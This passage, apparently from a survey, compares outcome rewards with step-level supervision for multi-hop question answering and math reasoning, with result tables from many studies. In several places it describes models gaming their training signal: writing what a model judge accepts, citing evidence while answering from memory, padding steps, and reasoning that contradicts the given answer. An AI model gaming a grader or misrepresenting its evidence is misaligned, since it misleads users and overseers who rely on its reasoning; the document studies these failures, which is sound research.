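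The rise from 0.608 to 0.697 is also hard to interpret, because the same small model supplied the reward and did the scoring. The agent may have learned to write what that model accepts, a problem that exact match doesn't have.

### How far to trust a model judge

Human checks of these judgements are limited. One VERITAS author labelled 100 examples and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 87 of them and with the small model on 91.

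A judge's instructions can also be looser than the property it is supposed to measure. Zhou and colleagues define good use of the passages as a valid summary or deduction, but they instruct the judge to check only whether the reasoning "considers" them. In one of their examples, Search-R1 had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. It retrieved a document that named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs, wrote that there was no information about her husband, and answered "partner", a word that describes Walter in the document. Zhou and colleagues rightly present this as a failure, but a judge that took its instructions literally could accept the reasoning because it does discuss the documents.

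On traces that Pham and colleagues selected for difficulty, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, separated supported from unsupported steps with an F1 of 81.5. Training on labels for this task raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 49.6 to 71.2. Judges should do better on ordinary traces.

A judge that is good at checking support may still miss other failures. Chu and colleagues tried three tools that compare a trace with the evidence, each set to wrongly flag no more than 5% of reliable traces. The best caught 11.0% of the local-global gap cases. A judge that compared the trace with the question caught 66.7% of the gap traces that pursued the wrong target. A reward based on checking steps against the evidence could therefore fail to penalize most spurious paths, since their steps are true.

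### Before and after an outcome reward

Researchers can see how an outcome reward changes a model's reasoning traces by comparing the same model before and after training. Pham and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models of three sizes, using GRPO. They rewarded one version for the F1 score of its answer. For the other, they added a reward for the share of its reasoning steps that a trained judge considered supported. Each table cell gives answer F1 on the multi-hop datasets, then the percentage of supported steps.

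| Model size | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.7, 67.7 | 39.1, 63.6 | 40.1, 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 49.1, 77.3 | 53.8, 77.7 | 55.2, 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 53.2, 78.3 | 60.2, 76.1 | 63.5, 79.1 |

The outcome reward made answers much better, but the reasoning's support for them fell slightly in two models and stayed about the same in the third. Adding the step reward improved both answers and support. Qwen3.5-27B, which measured support, had also helped to label the data that trained the step judge, so its measurements aren't independent of that judge. A second grader, Gemma, showed the same pattern, but a model from its family had also helped to label the data. The gains in answer F1 don't depend on any judge.

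In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found a much larger loss of support in a medical search agent. The agent answers exam questions and writes a summary of evidence in which each claim should cite a retrieved source. They first trained it on examples with well-supported claims, and then with an outcome reward. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that were uncited or unsupported by their cited source rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. Physicians who checked 300 cited claims agreed with the model judge on 91.3% of them.

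Chen and colleagues then made the reward for a right answer conditional on the evidence:

R = A × G + 0.5 × F + 0.2 × V − 0.1 × C.

In this reward, A is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. G is 1 only if every claim passes an automatic check against its own citations, so one unsupported claim makes the first term zero even when the answer is right. F measures how strongly the sources support the claims, V is the share of searches that return relevant text, and C is the share of the search budget used. This reward cut unsupported claims to 4.7%, with accuracy at 75.1%. With G removed and F kept, the rate of unsupported claims was 12.8%.

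Chen et al. also tested whether the agents depended on their evidence by replacing the retrieved passages with passages retrieved for other questions. Accuracy fell by about 5 points for the agent trained with the outcome reward and about 17 points for the agent trained with the conditional reward. They conclude that the outcome-reward agent retrieved evidence and then mostly answered from memory.

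This tests causal faithfulness, but it is ambiguous in the same way as tests that delete evidence, because an agent may rely on memory only when its passages are useless. Doing so would be sensible, and the outcome-reward agent was more accurate than the other agent when given irrelevant passages (69.4% against 58.5%). The rise in unsupported claims makes Chen and colleagues' explanation more likely, because an agent that relied on its passages should have had less trouble citing them.

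## The argument for labelling intermediate steps, premise by premise

If training on final answers can reward bad reasoning, the obvious remedy is to train on the steps as well. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) make this case for HotpotQA in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*: models can answer correctly without correct reasoning, so training should cover both. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

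1. Final answers leave several paths open.
2. Training often settles on a wrong one.
3. A wrong path has a cost, in new settings, in robustness or in trust.
4. Intermediate labels rule wrong paths out.
5. Such labels are available at an acceptable cost and quality.

Each premise can fail on its own. For example, if a spurious path does no harm in some application, nobody there has a reason to pay for labels.

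### Two benefits that are easy to confuse

Intermediate labels can exclude spurious paths. They can also give a model something to learn from when none of its attempts reaches the answer.

Suppose a question takes three hops, each hop offers ten links, and only one path reaches the answer. An agent that picks links at random succeeds about once in 1,000 walks, and it learns nothing from an outcome reward until then. With a reward for each correct hop, it gets its first reward after about ten walks. If it learned each hop from a single reward, it would need about 30 walks in all. This example has no spurious path, so the step reward only speeds up learning.

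In the film question, by contrast, the path through the directors earns plenty of reward, and the agent quickly learns this wrong path. A label helps here by adding information about which path the question asks for.

The distinction matters because some remedies provide only one of the benefits. Easier training questions can make rewards less rare, but they can't separate two reasoning paths that always succeed on the same questions. The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments. If accuracy rises after researchers add step rewards, the model may have stopped using spurious paths, or it may just have had more feedback to learn from.

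### What final answers can teach

For a single question, premise 1 follows mathematically because the training loss depends only on the total probability of all paths that end at the answer. The premise is weaker over a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues trained a path scorer on answers alone, and it still picked the annotated path for most ambiguous questions.

Written reasoning can vary more freely than a path in a graph. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose chess moves, with a reward that depended only on the move. When they allowed 2,048 tokens (word pieces) of output, the model often listed legal moves at length without analyzing them. With a limit of 1,024, its reasoning traces settled at about 200 tokens. Accuracy was similar in both cases, so the reward did not determine the form of the reasoning.

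Premise 2 faces a theoretical challenge. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare how much data a learner needs when it sees a reward for every step and when it sees only the total. Their learner has a dataset D of episodes that some earlier policy collected. Each episode has H steps and a total reward, which is the sum of the true step rewards. The learner picks a step-reward model r̂ from a set 𝓡 that includes the true one, choosing the model whose predictions best add up to the observed totals. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

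|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C(π) × log(|𝓡|/δ) / |D| ).

J(π) is the policy's true average reward, J_r̂(π) is its average reward according to the fitted model, and ≲ hides a constant factor. C(π) measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the probability that π reaches that state and takes that action and the same probability for the earlier policy.

The learner can now use r̂ in place of the missing step rewards and apply any method designed for them. It may need more data, but only by a factor polynomial in H. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step rewards in practice probably comes from limitations of current algorithms.

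Surprisingly, C concerns single actions rather than whole paths. Suppose every hop can lead to any of ten entities, and the data come from random walks. A particular six-hop path appears once in a million walks, but a particular link at a particular hop appears at least once in 100 walks. C is therefore at most 100 instead of a million, and the data needed shrink in proportion.

The coverage assumption excludes two important cases. If the earlier policy never took a necessary step, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The advantage also disappears for a language model that writes its reasoning word by word. In a graph, walks from the same question can meet again at the same entity, but a language model's state is all the text so far, and two different texts stay different as words are added. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single actions then amounts to coverage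 of whole texts.

For spurious paths, the theorem's more serious limit is its assumption that a bad step lowers the total reward. If the path through the actors and the path through the directors both always reach the right answer, a check of the final answer gives each a reward of 1, so both are optimal. The theorem therefore concerns how efficiently a model can learn to reach right answers, and it doesn't show that answers alone can exclude a spurious path.

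Even on efficiency, the result depends on having the data in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data, and gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in many settings. But it also constructs two-step problems where a learner with outcome rewards needs exponentially many samples in d, the number of parameters in the reward function. With step rewards, about d² samples are enough for a fixed accuracy.

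### When training finds the right path unaided

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task close to multi-hop question answering. The input lists the links of two separate chains and a starting point on one of them, and the model must name the end of that chain. The model can earn nearly the full reward by moving forwards link by link, or by moving back and forth along the right chain until it happens to reach the end.

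An outcome reward provably leads a simplified one-layer transformer to walk forwards along a chain, provided that enough training questions start near the end of the chain and so need only a few steps. The skill then extends to longer chains. Without these easy questions, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. The easy questions make the reward less rare without any step labels.

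This is good evidence against a strong version of premise 2, but the task has no spurious path that works on every training question. The competing strategy, wandering, is inefficient but still follows the links of the right chain. The obvious shortcut, jumping to one of the two ends at random, is right only half the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) extends the optimistic view to language models, arguing that rewarding right answers implicitly promotes correct reasoning. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a question as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. The earlier gradient example gives a reason to expect this effect when bad reasoning leads to wrong answers more often than good reasoning does, so premise 2 is strongest where bad reasoning still usually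 reaches the right answer.

### Early comparisons in mathematics

The first careful comparisons of answer and step supervision used mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. One version was trained on sampled solutions that reached the correct answer. Another was trained to imitate worked solutions written by people. At test time the model generated 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected among them. Human annotators checked solutions with correct answers for mistakes.

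| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with flawed reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Worked solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |

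Training on final answers gave almost the same accuracy as imitation but worse reasoning. In one solution, the model found the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The last column is noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

However, Uesato and colleagues also improved the reasoning without collecting step labels. Their reward model trained only on final answers matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. It had apparently learned to check steps because that was easier than solving the problem. When they trained the same starting model to score well on this reward model, rather than directly on final answers, the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning was 5.5% instead of 12.4%.

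They warn that this may not carry over to other tasks, because a wrong step in a mathematics problem rarely leads to the right number. Multi-hop questions are a much less favourable case. For example, going through a film's directors often gives the same genre as going through its actors, so training a reward model on answers would give it little signal to penalise the path through the directors.

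OpenAI's comparison used harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and trained reward models to choose among its solutions. The one trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems from a dataset called MATH, and it clearly beat one trained on final answers. But the two had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. To save on human work, the large step-trained model supplied the labels. They trained small reward models on one of three kinds of information:

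- whether the final answer was right
- whether the large model found any mistake in the solution
- where the first mistake was

Labels that located the mistake gave the best results at every dataset size, and checking a solution for any mistake worked better than checking its final answer. This comparison comes close to separating the two benefits. Checking for mistakes instead of checking the answer avoids rewarding solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Locating the mistake gives the reward model more to learn from, which matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error.

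Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions, though, and they judged the reward models only by final answers. So their experiment can't show whether step rewards change how a model reasons.

### Newer comparisons

Kim and colleagues first taught language models to write reasoning in a fixed format, then trained them with a reward for either the answer alone or both the answer and individual claims. A program could check each claim about chess against the rules and a chess engine, and could check the arithmetic in GSM8K.

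Each cell in the table gives the percentage of right answers, then the percentage of traces consistent with their answers. In chess, a trace is consistent if the chosen move has the highest estimated chance of winning in that trace.

| Task and model | Format training only | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | 21.2, 96.1 | 53.4, 72.1 | 53.6, 97.8 |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5, 97.8 | 54.1, 31.2 | 54.5, 98.5 |
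| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 44.6, 82.1 | 76.0, 62.1 | 76.3, 88.9 |

When rewarded only for its final answers, the Llama-based model contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. Step rewards hardly changed accuracy but fixed the contradictions, although they were based partly on the qualities that Kim and colleagues then measured.

A smaller study had the opposite result. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with a reward for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution. The model reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% under an answer reward. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its traces were logically valid, compared with 40% under the answer reward. The abstract describes the step-rewarded traces as more valid, which contradicts the study's results table. A reward weighted 90% on steps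 and 10% on the answer beat the answer reward on both measures, with 61.1% accuracy and 60% valid traces.

The sample is so small that the difference between 22% and 40% is only eight traces. Still, step rewards improved reasoning without improving accuracy in one study, and seem to have improved accuracy without improving reasoning in the other. Higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that step labels have removed spurious reasoning.

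### What a wrong path costs

Premise 3 has limited support. Uesato and colleagues tested their models on pre-algebra problems from another dataset, and all had error rates between 60% and 70%, with no clear trend by type of supervision. Lightman and colleagues used 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The reward model trained on step labels chose a correct answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers. But the step-trained model was also better on familiar problems, so its advantage persisted on new ones, which doesn't show that bad reasoning is especially harmful in new settings.

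The evidence from multi-hop questions is more direct. Qian and colleagues' search agents did better on MuSiQue after training on questions that resist shortcuts than after training on merely difficult ones. Both groups of agents learned from final answers, so the result supports premise 3 but not the use of intermediate labels. A legitimate shortcut, such as ignoring the redundant clue about Kaiser's reputation, may do no harm.

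Trust is a separate matter, because a user may need the reasoning even when the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues mention teaching, where a student needs correct steps, and question answering, where it is hard to rely on an answer without seeing its sources. They also found that when their system could skip the 30% of problems it was least sure of, errors on the rest fell about fivefold for models trained on worked solutions, but only threefold for the model trained on final answers, possibly because the reward model can judge confidence better when the steps are reliable.

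### How a label can fail to exclude a wrong path

A model can learn to predict intermediate labels without using them to answer. Suppose a network predicts the supporting facts and the answer as separate outputs, and is trained on the sum of their losses. Both losses can reach zero even if the answer never depends on the chosen facts. This is how XLNet could learn from supporting-fact labels and still rely on disconnected reasoning. A graph agent's answer is wherever its path ends, so changing the path can change the answer. Written reasoning falls between these two cases. The model produces its answer after the written steps, but it can still draw on the question and its memory, and Uesato and colleagues caution that the steps may not reflect its internal reasoning.

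A label can also test for the wrong property. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step that was false or that had to be undone to reach the right solution. An annotator following this rule would accept the spurious path's move from a film to its director, because the fact is true and the right genre is still reachable. To exclude this path, a label has to show whether the step fits the question.

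The opposite mistake is to reject a valid path because it differs from the labelled one. Suppose the problem is to find how many masks someone uses in two days if they go out three times a day and change masks four times per outing. One solution calculates 12 masks a day and doubles that. Another calculates six outings and multiplies by four. A reward that checks for the number 12 gives the second solution no credit for its first step. Palandye and colleagues' reward has this problem because it compares each step with a single reference. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid favouring one path.

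Finally, training can exploit a badly chosen step reward. A popular method rewards each step with the model's estimated chance of reaching a right answer after taking it. Jia and colleagues prove that this can make a worse policy look best. Take a simplified film question with two steps. The path through the directors is right 60% of the time. The path through the actors can always be right, but the current policy always takes a wrong turn after reaching them. The rewards are then

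- through the directors: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- through the actors, then the right turn: 0 + 1 = 1

The path through the directors earns more reward, although it is right less often. Jia and colleagues show that rewarding the change in the chance of success avoids this problem. If the current policy starts with a 60% chance of success, the path through the actors earns −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 and the path through the directors earns 0 + 0 = 0.

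But these changes always add up to the final outcome minus the starting chance. If both paths always reached the right answer, they would receive the same total reward. A step reward computed this way can make learning easier, but it can't exclude a spurious path that always reaches the right answer.

Other step rewards can encourage padding, because a model may earn credit for easy or repeated steps. Palandye and colleagues' step-rewarded model wrote much longer solutions than the references. Padding may not fully explain the length, since only 64% of its steps matched the reference in the 45-question sample, compared with 77% for the answer-rewarded model. When a language model judges the steps, as in VERITAS, the agent may also learn to write what the judge accepts.

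### The price of labels

Lan, He and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey on Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* that labelling true paths is expensive and that datasets generally provide only questions and answers. But eight of the 11 datasets in their overview include a formal query for each question, often because the builders generated the questions from queries. Labelling is therefore expensive for questions that people ask naturally, but not for constructed ones.

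Labelling a model's own reasoning takes a lot of human work. OpenAI collected about 1.09 million step labels and kept roughly 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions. Before starting the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions. DeepMind's much smaller effort produced 1,560 labelled solutions after the researchers removed about 20% of the data because the annotators disagreed too often with others or the problems were ambiguous. Choosing convincing wrong solutions to label can reduce the work, and Lightman and colleagues estimate that it made their labels 2.6 times as useful.

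Outcome rewards require less labelling work, which is one reason to prefer them. Uesato and colleagues point out that a final answer in GSM8K takes one to four tokens to write, while a worked solution takes hundreds. They recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists. They add that step feedback requires people to understand the task well, whereas a developer can optimize a chip layout for power use and area without knowing how an expert would design it. By their criterion, exact match on a multi-hop question may be reliable, but it is incomplete if users also care about the reasoning.

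Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer labels. Lee and colleagues select sentences whose removal lowers a model's confidence in the answer and whose addition raises it, recovering 87% of the annotated evidence sentences. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to label each step of a solution and then predict whether its answer is right, rewarding only the prediction. Their four-billion-parameter model learned to check steps well from 3,200 traces with no step labels. Such training works when checking the steps helps to predict the outcome, but on a spurious path that reaches the right answer, finding the bad step would make the prediction worse.

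### The premises side by side

| Premise | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Holds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers leave several paths open | Paths with the same answer get the same reward; Kim and colleagues found different reasoning styles at similar accuracy | Gao and colleagues' scorer often found the annotated path from answers pooled across questions | The paths succeed on the same training questions |
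| 2. Training often settles on a wrong one | The gradient example; contradictory chess traces in Kim and colleagues | Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training can find the right path; Jia and colleagues show that outcomes can be enough to learn good policies | The wrong path is likely at the start and rarely fails |
| 3. A wrong path has a cost | Qian and colleagues' better results with shortcut-resistant questions; easier abstention in Uesato and colleagues | No clear trend on new problems in Uesato and colleagues; legitimate shortcuts | The coincidence behind the path breaks in use, or users need the reasoning |
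| 4. Labels rule wrong paths out | Lightman and colleagues' comparison with identical solutions; restored consistency in Kim and colleagues | Disconnected reasoning in XLNet despite labels; less valid traces in Palandye and colleagues | The answer depends on the labelled step, and the label tests whether the step fits the question and accepts every valid path |
| 5. Labels are affordable and good enough | Queries included with eight of 11 graph datasets; inferred labels in Lee and colleagues and Fan and colleagues | The scale of OpenAI's labelling; annotator disagreement in Uesato and colleagues | The questions come from known paths, or a program can check the steps |

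## Intermediate labels from annotators and dataset construction

Intermediate labels range from a pair of passages to an executable program, and the less detailed ones still allow many wrong reasoning paths. A question from *Compositional Self-Improvement* illustrates the difference: "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" King George III issued the proclamation, and he died in 1820.

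George III was still king when he died in 1820, so his reign ended the same year. A model that looks up the year a reign ended instead of the year the monarch died will be right about him and every other monarch who died on the throne, but wrong about Edward VIII, who abdicated in 1936 and died in 1972.

### Five ways to label one question

The table starts with the label that fixes the least of the path and ends with the one that fixes the most.

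| Label | For this question | Wrong solutions it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting passages | The articles on the proclamation and on George III | Taking 1820 from a sentence about his successor's accession; picking the only year of death in the text |
| Supporting sentences | One sentence on who issued the proclamation, one on the king's reign and death | Reading 1820 as the end of the reign; ignoring the sentence about the proclamation |
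| Entity triples | (Royal Proclamation of 1763, issued by, George III); (George III, year of death, 1820) | Predicting both triples but taking the answer from somewhere else |
| Sub-questions with answers | Who issued the proclamation? George III. What year did George III die? 1820 | Answering a sub-question by a shortcut, such as naming whoever was king in 1763 |
| Relation path or program | From the proclamation, follow "issued by", then "year of death" | None if a computer runs the path; answering from memory if not |

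Passage and sentence labels show only where the evidence is. A triple names the relation, so a wrong relation such as "end of reign" no longer matches the label. But triples can leave out the last operation. For example, if a question asks which of two people was born first, they give the two birth dates but not the comparison. Sub-questions fix the order of the hops, because the second contains the answer to the first. A program also includes the comparison, and running it forces the answer to come from the reasoning path.

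The ranking isn't strict, since a triple states its relation more exactly than a sub-question in ordinary words does. The sufficiency labels of Trivedi and colleagues don't fit in the ranking because they mark whether a text contains enough information to answer the question but don't identify the reasoning path through it.

HotpotQA marks supporting facts but not their order, so researchers who want a chain have to reconstruct it. *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* (2019) puts the passage that contains the answer last and discards questions that remain ambiguous.

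For finding passages, the order may not matter much. Hu and Ji (2026), in *S²LMR*, trained a retriever that picks one passage at a time. One version learned MuSiQue's annotated order. The other received only the set of needed passages and minimized

L = −β log Σ exp(−L_π / β), taken over every order π,

where L_π is the ordinary loss if the passages come in order π. With a small β, this is close to the loss for whichever order the model finds easiest. The version without order labels found exactly the right passages for 69% of MuSiQue questions, compared with 67% for the other. When Hu and Ji trained on HotpotQA and tested on MuSiQue, training without a fixed order again did better, at 60% against 54%. These scores count only which passages the retriever found, so they don't show whether order labels would help a model to reason from them.

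### Predicting the label alongside the answer

The simplest way to train on a label is to make it an extra task. In Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, the creators of 2WikiMultiHopQA did this with BigBird, a language model for long texts. Their joint loss was

L = λ₁ L_sentences + λ₂ L_triples + λ₃ L_answer,

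where each λ is a weight. The three tasks share the network that reads the text, but the model makes each prediction separately.

Ho and colleagues measured accuracy, shortcut use and robustness separately. The shortcut was position, because the needed sentence is often the first in its paragraph. They tested for it by adding sentences to the paragraphs. For robustness, they altered the questions, either by changing "born first" to "born later" or by asking about a single hop of the original. These are the results on 2WikiMultiHopQA:

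| Trained on | Exact match | Reduction after adding an unrelated sentence (%) | Exact match on altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 72.0 | 13.4 | 37.1 |
| Answers and sentences | 72.8 | 11.0 | 34.3 |
| Answers and triples | 72.3 | 7.7 | 32.7 |
| All three | 73.6 | 8.9 | 34.2 |

The labels made the model slightly more accurate and less dependent on position, but worse on the altered questions. The shortcut test is also narrow, because a model can stop relying on position and still skip a hop.

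They repeated the experiment on 4,588 HotpotQA questions for which crowd workers had written triples. Sentence and triple labels together raised answer F1 from 66.4 to 69.4. The shortcut results were mixed. An unrelated sentence reduced exact match by 3.0% without labels, 1.1% with sentence labels and 6.7% with triple labels. On 134 altered questions that people had checked, exact match fell from 37.3 with answers alone to 31.3 with all three tasks. Exact match stayed at about 40 on a larger set of 659 questions, which includes unchecked ones.

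Their counts for 2WikiMultiHopQA suggest why the triples didn't help with altered questions. The model trained on answers and triples predicted the triples correctly for 6,851 of the 12,576 altered questions, and it answered 32.8% of those correctly. The same totals imply that it answered 32.5% correctly when its triples were wrong, so getting the triples right made almost no difference to the answer. The model trained on all three tasks answered 37.5% correctly when its triples were right and 30.7% when they were wrong.

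The altered set mixes two types of question, so the link could be stronger within one type than in these totals. But even for single-hop questions, where the triple contains the answer, a model can predict that Charles of Valois's father was Philip III of France and still answer incorrectly when asked who his father was.

### Writing the path before the answer

A language model can instead write the path first, so that the path becomes part of the input for the answer. Yavuz, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction*, built PathFiD this way. It extends FiD, a model that encodes each passage separately and then generates an answer from all of them. PathFiD's output is one sequence: the title of the first passage, the numbers of its supporting sentences, the same for the second passage, and then the answer. Training minimizes

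−Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X),

where yᵢ is the i-th word piece of the sequence and X is the encoded text. For the George III question, the model would name both articles and their key sentences before it wrote "1820".

T5-large reached 64.4% exact match on HotpotQA when trained to write only answers and 65.8% when trained to write the path as well. On IIRC, another dataset based on Wikipedia, the scores were 63.4% and 65.2%. An extended version, PathFiD+, reached 72.7% on HotpotQA, but it also reads passages in pairs. Yavuz and colleagues don't report a model that reads pairs without path labels, so much of this gain may come from the pairing.

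Writing the path also raised the share of answers that appeared in the annotated supporting sentences from 90.8% to 92.1%. In 90.3% of cases, PathFiD's answer appeared in the sentences it had just listed; the remaining answers came from somewhere else or used different words. Appearing in the right sentence is also a weak test of reasoning, because "1820" passes whether the model read it as the year the king died or the year his reign ended.

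A model may learn the format of a label without its content. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) describes a model that learned to end its answers with evidence codes. The share of answers in the right format rose from just over half to between 86% and 89%, but the score for citing the right evidence stayed below 3%. This is an extreme case, because the model had no documents to consult and would have had to memorize the codes.

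### Working through one hop at a time

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Locate Then Ask*, use supporting sentences to build sub-questions. One of their HotpotQA examples asks what city Marine Air Control Group 28 is located in. Their system works in steps:

1. A reader picks the sentence for the first hop, which says that a squadron is based at Marine Corps Air Station Cherry Point.
2. A question generator turns this sentence, plus the words it shares with the original question, into "What is the base of Marine Air Control Group 28?"
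3. A single-hop model answers this sub-question with the name of the air station.
4. The reader receives the sub-question and its answer, and either continues to another hop or gives the final answer, Havelock.

The dataset supplies labels for the sentences but not for the sub-questions. The generator and the single-hop model learned from SQuAD's mostly single-hop questions. The reader's loss is

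L = λ₁ L_hop + λ₂ L_stop + λ₃ L_final + L_answer,

where L_hop covers the choice of sentences at each intermediate hop, L_stop the decision to finish, and L_final the choice of all supporting sentences at the end.

With the language model ELECTRA as the reader, this raised exact match on HotpotQA answers from 69.5% to 70.1%. The share of questions with both the answer and the supporting sentences exactly right rose from 46.8% to 48.6%. The plain ELECTRA reader also predicts supporting sentences, so the comparison shows the effect of using the labels hop by hop rather than just having them. With BERT, the share with both exactly right rose from 38.7% to 40.3%, but answer accuracy fell slightly.

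The sub-questions helped only when they were good. When Wang and colleagues used sub-questions from two earlier methods, answer accuracy was 68.6% and 69.3%, both lower than the plain reader's. One of these methods split the Marine question without using the passages, and its first sub-question was "Which Marine Air Control Group 28?"

Another difficulty with step-by-step training is that the model learns later hops from correct earlier ones, but in use it has to build on its own choices, which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore put some mistaken sentences into the training data, and leaving them out lowered the joint score by 1.2 points. However, Hu and Ji found that their retriever did better when it always trained on correct earlier passages. In a test on 100 questions with 400,000 candidate passages each, it ranked a wrong passage above the right one for 4% of questions, compared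 with 12% when it trained on its own earlier choices. The tasks differ too much to say which approach is better in general.

### Full paths compared with answers alone

Yih and colleagues ran the classic test of full path labels, and built WebQuestionsSP partly for this purpose. Their system proposes many candidate queries for each question and learns to rank them. When it learns from answers alone, each candidate's training score is the F1 of the answers it returns. When it learns from annotated queries, candidates inconsistent with the annotated query get zero, and the others keep their F1 score. The questions and the rest of the system stay the same.

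On 1,639 test questions, the annotated queries raised average F1 from 66.8 to 71.7 and the share of questions answered completely correctly from 58.8% to 63.9%. The system trained on answers sometimes confused related relations. For example, a question about the songs Justin Bieber writes calls for the relation between a composer and compositions, but "music.artist.track" connects an artist to recordings.

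Yih and colleagues suspect that the labels helped because Freebase is large and offers many paths from a question's entity to its answer. They add that labels may help little where there are few such paths.

The system from 2016 is long outdated, but two studies from 2026 ask similar questions about language models. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GAPD*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that queries a knowledge graph step by step. At each step, their method finds the point on the annotated path whose entities best match the ones the agent has reached. It then gives the same model the next annotated action as a hint and adjusts the credit for each word piece the agent wrote:

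credit = answer credit + λ × [log p(word piece with hint) − log p(word piece without hint)],

with a limit on the size of the bracket. The agent therefore gets less credit for a wrong relation than for the correct steps around it.

F1 rose from 83.4 with the outcome reward alone to 86.1 on WebQuestionsSP, and from 53.8 to 55.1 on GraphQ, another graph dataset. The outcome-reward baseline had already used annotated actions to prepare examples for an earlier stage of training, so the gain comes from continuing to use the labels during reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show how the agent would do without any path labels.

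Pfeifer, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions about scientific publications. Training it to copy annotated queries gave 69% exact match, while reinforcement learning based on answers gave 47%. On question templates missing from the training data, reinforcement learning did better, with 53% against 40%. The model trained on queries had apparently come to rely on familiar templates.

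The two versions differed in more than their labels. The reinforcement-learning version updated all of the model's parameters and wrote out its reasoning, while the other trained a small set of added parameters and wrote only the query. Pfeifer and colleagues also put the correct entities and relations in every prompt, which gave even the model trained on answers most of the path. This test therefore can't show whether labels prevent the kind of mistake Yih and colleagues saw in the Bieber question.

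A closer comparison kept reinforcement learning and added rewards for matching the annotated query's wording and length. Exact match fell from 47% to 44% overall and from 53% to 48% on the new templates. Each figure comes from a single run, so the drops may be partly due to chance.

### When several paths are valid

A reward for matching one reference query can penalize a valid alternative. Palandye and colleagues' step reward could do this, and Yih and colleagues' rule can too, for example when a candidate uses the reverse form of an annotated relation.

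Sun and colleagues try to avoid this by not correcting an action that leads to the same entities as the annotated one. They also use entities to match the agent's position to the annotated path, because an agent on a valid detour may be a step ahead or behind. When they matched by step number instead, F1 on WebQuestionsSP dropped to 79.3, about four points below training without intermediate labels.

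But the same leniency allows some spurious steps. In the George III example, "end of reign" and "year of death" both give 1820, so a method that compares only results would treat them as equivalent. Rejecting "end of reign" while still accepting a true synonym of "year of death" requires labels that specify which relations mean the same thing.

Intermediate labels are harder to predict when annotators word them freely. For the HotpotQA triples in the study by Ho and colleagues, crowd workers used 4,791 different relations, including "is in" and "is located in". Grouping similar ones still left 2,526. Each question had three annotations, and the researchers picked one at random. The model got all the triples right for only 6.5% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with about 46% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the relations come from a fixed list.

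### Cost and disagreement

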